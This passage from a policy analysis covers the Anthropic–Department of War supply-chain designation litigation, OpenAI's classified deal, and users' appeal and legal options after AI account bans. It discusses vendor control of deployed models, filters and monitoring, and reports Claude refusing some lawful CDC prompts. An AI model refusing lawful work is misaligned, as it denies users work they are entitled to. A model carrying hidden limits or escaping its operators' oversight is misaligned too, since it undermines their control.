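Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the justification afterwards in a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

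### What contractors had to do

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin that one of the two designations did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, or even from using it as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

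Before they heard this, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Lin temporarily blocked many of the measures in March, so nobody knows how accurate that estimate was.

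The department's chief information officer also ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future defence contracts. This is a flow-down clause, similar to the one Anthropic uses to make customers apply its regional rules.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on March 9.

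The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from legislation that Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign-made technology. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, if an "adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones the department considered. A district court can review whether the secretary followed the statute and gave reasons that the evidence supports.

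The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader because it covers manipulation as well as sabotage of a product, by "any person" rather than only an adversary. An agency head needs a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers and must notify the company, with an exception for urgent national security needs (U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*). A company notified of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

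In California, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation on March 26. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not shown that he considered any alternatives, and that the risk assessment came from the wrong official. The government, she found, had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. But she left the department free to stop buying Claude.

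The government's changing account of the danger hurt its case. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he described only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. Officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, even though the government suspected the company of being a saboteur.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department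 of War* (2026). They held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Their concern applies whether or not Anthropic can interfere with the model during a battle, because if nobody can fully inspect a model, the buyer has to trust its maker. On the retaliation claim, the title of Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the refused contract terms rather than to Anthropic's speech.

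Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the 2018 law is broader, but they disagree more directly about the Constitution. By itself, the argument about unpredictability would apply equally to any other black-box model, since the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than the rest. Only the department's distrust set Anthropic apart, and that distrust rested mostly on Anthropic having refused the department's terms, asked questions and criticised it in public. This behaviour is weak evidence that the company would sabotage a weapon, but better evidence that it might train its own limits into a future model, as AI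 companies routinely do with their commercial products.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate a narrower set of threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the full court would probably take the case. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but Lin has struck down the wider boycott.

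### What a provider can see inside a classified network

Anthropic could not have enforced its two limits by technical means. Once it hands a model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. To make changes, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before installing.

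If an officer used Claude to build files on a million Americans, Anthropic would therefore learn of it only if somebody told the company. Anthropic could ask, but the department treated one such question as a reason for distrust. An Anthropic executive had reportedly asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Michael listed this in his memo as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

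Training is the only form of control that stays with a model after delivery. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice. But the incident supports the department's more modest worry that a vendor's caution can unintentionally interfere with lawful government work.

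### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had made its own deal to supply models for classified systems. The Center for American Progress suggests that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused.

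OpenAI's limit on weapons depends mainly on existing law and policy. The contract language it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Defense Department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. The department can revise the directive, though OpenAI maintained that the contract preserves the rules as they stood at signing.

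The limit on surveillance also rested on existing law at first. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI and the department added contract wording that prohibits intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This seems to cover the data-broker example, so it goes beyond a promise to obey the law. But it covers only intentional surveillance and is tied to applicable law.

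OpenAI relied more on technical measures. Its models run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, OpenAI operates and updates the filters, and employees with security clearances help oversee the work. Keeping the model in a data centre makes it hard to use in a drone that has lost its connection. However, the model could still choose targets and send the list to the drone before take-off. A filter might detect a request to track someone but be unable to determine whether that person is an American. If a cleared employee found a violation, secrecy law would probably prevent them from telling the public.

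In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the department as a customer, and outsiders cannot inspect the filters. If the filters work as OpenAI described, they give OpenAI more control over its models in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department thus let OpenAI have a power to intervene that it had cited as a danger in Anthropic's case. The department could reply that it had less reason to fear OpenAI's use of that power, because OpenAI had agreed to respect the department's judgement of what is lawful.

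### Who should set the limits

The case for the department begins with democratic accountability, since voters can replace a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but Amodei is unelected. A contractual ban also has to be interpreted, possibly in an emergency. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed in December that officials could call the company to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a vendor to answer. If a command system used models from five companies, the officer might also have to know five sets of rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor on which a mission depends creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

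The simplest argument for Anthropic's position is that a supplier may decide what to sell. Anthropic also knows how its model fails, which the department's lawyers may not know. Amodei said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Limiting the military to "lawful" uses is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the department's own lawyers decide first what the law allows, and a classified use may never come before a judge.

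The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to refuse Claude, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic after it declined the new terms. Anthropic's argument supports limits that a customer knows about before signing, but it would not justify a hidden refusal that soldiers discover during an operation.

If Lin's view prevails, companies can keep limits stricter than the law, but these limits will often achieve little because the department can buy from another supplier, as it did within hours. Limits would bind the military only if every leading supplier adopted them. The democratic objection would then be strongest, because a few companies would have made a rule for the armed forces that no legislature had passed.

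Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that insists on such a limit risks exclusion from the department's supply chain, even as a subcontractor. A company with many civilian customers might accept that risk, but a start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors could not. The suppliers closest to military work would therefore be the least able to refuse any of that work.

Congress could settle much of this dispute by restricting the use of purchased data or requiring a human decision before a weapon fires. If it instead expressly permitted what Anthropic forbids, Anthropic could no longer argue that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Its objection to autonomous weapons would remain, because that objection is about the reliability of the models, which legislation would not change.

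## What appeal, disclosure and court review exist

Suppose the homework firm's students spend a week studying the poison gases of the First World War. The provider's classifier flags several hundred of their questions, and the provider's software closes the firm's account. The app stops working for 8,000 students, although neither they nor the firm broke a rule. The firm can appeal to the provider, sue under the contract or complain to a regulator. If an official asked for the closure, the firm may also be able to sue the government.

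### Appealing to the provider

According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may" give a user details and reasons when it acts against an account. The user can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI "may reassess". On that page, OpenAI sets no deadline and does not promise that a different person will decide the appeal. If the firm receives no reasons, it has to guess whether OpenAI acted because of the gas questions, a stolen key or a payment problem.

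Individual appeals are also a slow way to correct a fault that affects many accounts. According to a support reply in the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, OpenAI reported in its status updates that it had resolved a mass suspension of 5 July 2026. Support later told one user that his ban dated from the day before the mass suspension, that a specialist team had reviewed his case by hand, and that its decision was final.

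The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes reports of whole companies losing access to Claude, and warns that access, appeals and billing may then be handled separately. The post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the homework firm should find out in advance whether its administrator could still cancel the subscription after a ban.

### What the ban figures show

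Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It had banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and its later reports cover 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
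| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase on the page or break the bans down by reason. A wave of accounts opened by bots could explain much of the rise in bans. Reversals could have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or made one kind of mistake that was easy to recognise.

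The share of bans that users appeal is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong. A spammer who loses one of 1,000 accounts won't bother to appeal, and neither will an innocent person who doesn't know how or who switches to a rival. The success rate of appeals covers only the people who appealed, and the company that banned them decides the outcome, so a wrongful ban counts as correct if the reviewer repeats the original mistake.

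The 2026 figures are therefore compatible with very different error rates. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4 per cent of its bans. If users who did not appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as appeals succeeded, it made about 1.2 million. The true number could lie outside that range, because reviewers can wrongly reject or grant appeals.

Anthropic could measure the error rate by having someone outside the original team check 2,000 randomly chosen bans. If 5 per cent of all bans were wrong, the error rate in the sample would usually be within one percentage point of that figure. The work would take about 670 hours at 20 minutes a case.

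OpenAI's numbers are harder to use for this purpose. The company publishes counts of government data requests and child-safety reports, and its EU reports cover content moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company classed warnings to users as suspensions of service, so treating that category as a count of lost accounts would overstate how many were lost.

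### Suing under the contract

The firm's contract probably favours the provider. In *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all of the 13 services they studied in early 2023 gave users ownership of the output and made them responsible if it infringed copyright. OpenAI required users to cover its losses from claims over their use of ChatGPT. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model, limited the developer's liability to $100.

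The terms gave providers similar freedom to ban users. Even where users helped to moderate a service, the provider kept the right to decide whether someone had broken the rules and what the penalty would be. Midjourney, an image service, told users, "We are not a democracy." Edwards and colleagues concluded that users had few meaningful ways to contest arbitrary decisions. Their sample was small and is now old. They could not access contracts between businesses, but thought small firms probably faced a similar imbalance.

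Suppose the firm earns $50,000 a month, pays the provider $3,000 a month and loses access for three weeks. It loses about $35,000 in sales, plus the subscribers who leave for good. If the contract limits damages to a year's fees, the firm can recover at most $36,000, and a lawsuit could easily cost that much. The firm would also have to overcome the clause that lets a provider suspend an account on suspicion, which is discussed in the section on contract bans.

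Consumer law in many countries can cancel unfair contract terms, but it generally doesn't protect business customers. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have restricted unfair terms that model providers impose on small companies, but lawmakers dropped that provision from the final version.

The students have even less to rely on, because they never signed a contract with the provider. Woods (2024), in *The New Social Contracts*, argues that courts applying contract law mostly consider whether the parties agreed freely and give little weight to harm to anyone else. Courts can already refuse to enforce private agreements that conflict with public policy, and Woods proposes that state attorneys general sue on behalf of residents when platform terms do so. He calls this his "ugly, second-best solution" because it lets unelected judges second-guess private bargains. It would work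 better against a term that harms the public broadly, such as a ban on honest safety research, than against the mistaken suspension of one firm.

### Constitutional rights and private companies

If the provider closed the account on its own initiative, the firm has no constitutional claim in the United States, because the First Amendment and the right to due process restrict only the government. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a private company can count as the government in a few situations, such as when it performs a function that traditionally only the state performed, when the government compels its action, or when the two act jointly. Hosting other people's speech is not a traditional state function. A federal appeals court applied that reasoning to YouTube in *Prager University v. Google* (2020). Selling access to a language model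 is no closer to a traditional state function than hosting speech is.

A banned firm has a better chance in court if an official was behind the ban. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done about the listed books. The Supreme Court held this informal censorship unconstitutional.

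The Court returned to the problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it and had offered one of them leniency on other violations. An official cannot do indirectly what the Constitution bars her from doing directly, as the Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* explains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), courts must distinguish officials' attempts to "convince" from their attempts to "coerce". A court looks at the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

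The NRA won a unanimous ruling that it had stated a valid claim, but an appeals court later held the regulator immune from damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to get a court to rule on a claim of government pressure. Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. The platforms had removed similar posts for their own reasons, so the plaintiffs could not show that an official's pressure had caused a particular removal or would probably cause another. Before the ruling, The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* contrasted the plaintiffs, who struggled to show that they faced future censorship,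 with the NRA, whose former insurers were still refusing to deal with it.

### Testing two government requests

A recent case is closer to what an app developer might face. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group about sightings of immigration officers in Chicago, and Kreisau Group made an app called Eyes Up. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a judge found that then Attorney General Pamela Bondi and then Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing Facebook and Apple. Judge Jorge Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* forbade officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook to suppress the group.

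Facebook and Apple were not parties to the suit (Bloomberg Government, *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos*). The judge could tell officials to stop the pressure, but Facebook could still keep the group offline. The ruling is also only preliminary. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that the government had in effect already won because it had sidelined both tools for months.

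Suppose an immigration official calls a model provider and asks it to cut off an app that summarises public reports of raids. She adds that her department is reviewing the provider's federal contracts. This closely resembles *Vullo*, because she has power over the company, mentions a consequence and wants to suppress speech. If she only says she would appreciate the company's help, the case is much weaker.

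The developer's main difficulty is finding out that an official contacted the provider. Bondi publicly announced that Facebook had removed Rosado's group after her department contacted the company. If an official kept the contact private, the developer would see only a notice that it had breached the usage policy, and the provider could truthfully say that it had concerns of its own. Like the *Murthy* plaintiffs, the developer would then struggle to show that the government caused the provider's decision.

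The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 would be hard to challenge under these rulings. An excluded security company could argue that OpenAI had reason to read the request as a threat, because Commerce had shut down Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. The company would still have to show that OpenAI would have given it access without the request and would do so if the pressure stopped. OpenAI's plan for an open launch supports the first point. But OpenAI made the model generally available within two weeks, so a court would probably find nothing left to stop.

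A more basic problem is that *Vullo* protects speech, and officials seem to have worried about the model's hacking ability, not anyone's opinions. A company that wants a tool to test its network may not have a free speech claim. It could try suing under administrative law, but federal courts generally review only an agency's final actions, and the government would argue that a request is not a final action. The customer that sued over Fable, by contrast, had a formal order to challenge.

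### Reasons and outside review in the EU

A banned user has more rights under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), if it applies. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the rights depend on the kind of service:

- Every intermediary service must explain in plain language how it moderates content, and must consider users' fundamental rights when it enforces its terms. All but the smallest must report each year on their moderation, including the possible error rate of their automated tools.
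- Hosting services, which store information for users, must give specific reasons when they suspend an account because of what the user supplied. They must disclose any use of automation in the decision and explain how to challenge it.
- Online platforms, hosting services that also spread users' content to the public, must accept free complaints for at least six months. Software alone may not decide them. The user can also choose a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days.

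Taking a dispute to the outside body costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. But the body's decision is not binding, and a small app could lose its customers in 90 days. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint and settlement rules.

Lawyers disagree about which of these categories, if any, covers a hosted model. Edwards and colleagues argue that a host stores what users provide, whereas a model provider sells access to a model that generates its own content. They would amend the DSA to cover model providers. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that ChatGPT is already a hosting service, with features of both a search engine and a platform, because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT that they build and share. Their argument is most convincing for the shared custom versions and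 weakest for a bare API, where the customer sends a prompt, receives an answer and publishes nothing on the provider's site.

On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT must meet the additional duties by January 2027, which include assessing and reducing risks, including those to users' rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, count 159.1 million search users in the EU. They say it remains unclear how far the designation covers the chat function, which often answers without searching the web.

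ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't by itself give a banned user the right to complain or go to an outside body, because those rights apply to online platforms. But OpenAI's 2025 report says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the DSA's complaint rules, and it lists ChatGPT, but not the API, among the services it covers. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the DSA covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its consumer service. A student with her own ChatGPT account may therefore be able to use the DSA's complaint process, while the homework firm, which uses the API, may not.

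A user's rights to be given reasons for a ban and to complain about it also depend on why the provider imposed it. They apply when a service objects to information the user provided, which includes a question about nerve agents but may not include a failed identity check or a ban based on who the user's shareholders are.

Data protection law partly fills the gap for individuals. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for the data a company holds about them and can object to some decisions made entirely by software. If the company refuses, they can complain to a regulator. The homework firm can't use these rights for its own account because only individuals have them. At the end of 2023, Edwards and colleagues found that 9 of the 13 services they studied still offered only an email address for data protection complaints.

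### Access for outside researchers

Researchers could find out whether a provider wrongly bans certain groups more often than others, though they cannot reopen the firm's account. Under the DSA, vetted researchers can request internal data from very large services to study systemic risks, and other researchers can use publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

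Experience with social networks suggests that formal access may be of little use in practice. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examined 19 services that the Commission had designated and studied four platforms in more detail. X ended its academic programme in 2023 and moved researchers to paid plans costing up to $5,000 a month. Reddit began charging about $12,000 a year for a typical research project. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. All four platforms still gave commercial partners extensive access.

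Burnat and Davidson also found that platforms restricted access within six months of introducing new AI features. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, since platforms also had a commercial reason to charge for data that AI developers wanted. Their audit relied mainly on documents and ended in 2024, before the EU's detailed procedure for vetted researchers took effect.

The public-data route will be less useful for ChatGPT than for X, because most conversations are private. A researcher can send her own test prompts, but OpenAI's terms ban unsolicited safety testing. Lawmakers could protect researchers who test in good faith and report what they find. The provider would then have to pay staff to distinguish researchers from attackers, and any attacker could claim to be a researcher. Registering researchers in advance would reduce that risk, but the company would then know which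 accounts to treat with special care.

### Repairing the gaps

A firm cannot follow or contest criteria it has never seen. Providers could publish each ground for a ban, with examples and the usual penalty, and show the detailed thresholds only to an independent auditor. The government could likewise disclose which models its unpublished framework covers and who may become a trusted partner, while keeping the hacking tests classified. Writing and updating such rules would take lawyers and engineers some time. The serious objection is that attackers would read the rules too, but how much that helps them depends on the detail published. An attacker learns little from a rule that exploit code requires an identity check, because he would find that out the first time he was refused. If he learns which shared payment details link his accounts, he can avoid the link by using different cards.

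Providers can notify users of restrictions with relatively little work. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic responded to a backlash by promising to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. A law could require every provider to do the same, and also to explain the reason, the part software played and how to appeal. Providers would mainly have to do some engineering and answer more appeals. But a criminal who receives a notice also learns that the provider has detected him, perhaps before investigators have finished. The DSA exempts deceptive bulk advertising from its duty to give reasons, and a law for AI models could similarly allow a short delay in notice if an employee records why it is necessary.

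The firm would need someone outside the company to hear its case to get a neutral decision. The EU could extend outside dispute settlement to hosted models and small business customers, and other countries could copy it. About 356,000 of Anthropic's appeals in the first half of 2026 did not lead to a reversal. If 5 per cent of those users went to an outside body at an assumed $200 a case, it would cost about $3.6 million. Spammers might flood a free service, so the body could charge a small fee and refund it to anyone with a reasonable case. Providers would also object to showing outsiders how they detect attacks, and to letting someone who won't be blamed for an attack decide who gets access. Those objections are a good reason to make the outside body's decisions non-binding for the most dangerous functions, but a weak reason to do so for ordinary accounts.

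When an official asks for a ban, the company can blame the government and the government can call the decision voluntary. Congress could require officials to put such requests in writing, name the legal basis, if any, and file a copy with an inspector general. The company would then tell the affected user about the request, after a delay if necessary. This would take officials time and could discourage them from passing on useful warnings about hackers, so the rule should cover only requests to restrict someone, not the sharing of threat information. An official could still telephone to avoid leaving a record, but that would break the rule, which would help the user in court.

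In August, the Center for American Progress, which wants disclosure and court review of government restrictions, described two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Court review takes time, and officials may be unable to show a company classified evidence. A statute could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. The judge could examine classified evidence in private, though the company would then have to argue against evidence it had not seen.

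None of these measures would keep the homework app running on Monday morning. When a ban affects a customer's own users, a law could require the provider to offer limited service for two weeks, with a weaker model and stricter filters, while it reviews the case. The students could finish their term and the firm could look for another supplier. The provider would have to maintain and closely monitor this service. An attacker hiding behind the firm would also get two more weeks, so the provider should be able to cut off individual users, or the whole account if it can document an immediate danger. If the firm had attached a separate code to each student, the provider might have to block only a few students.
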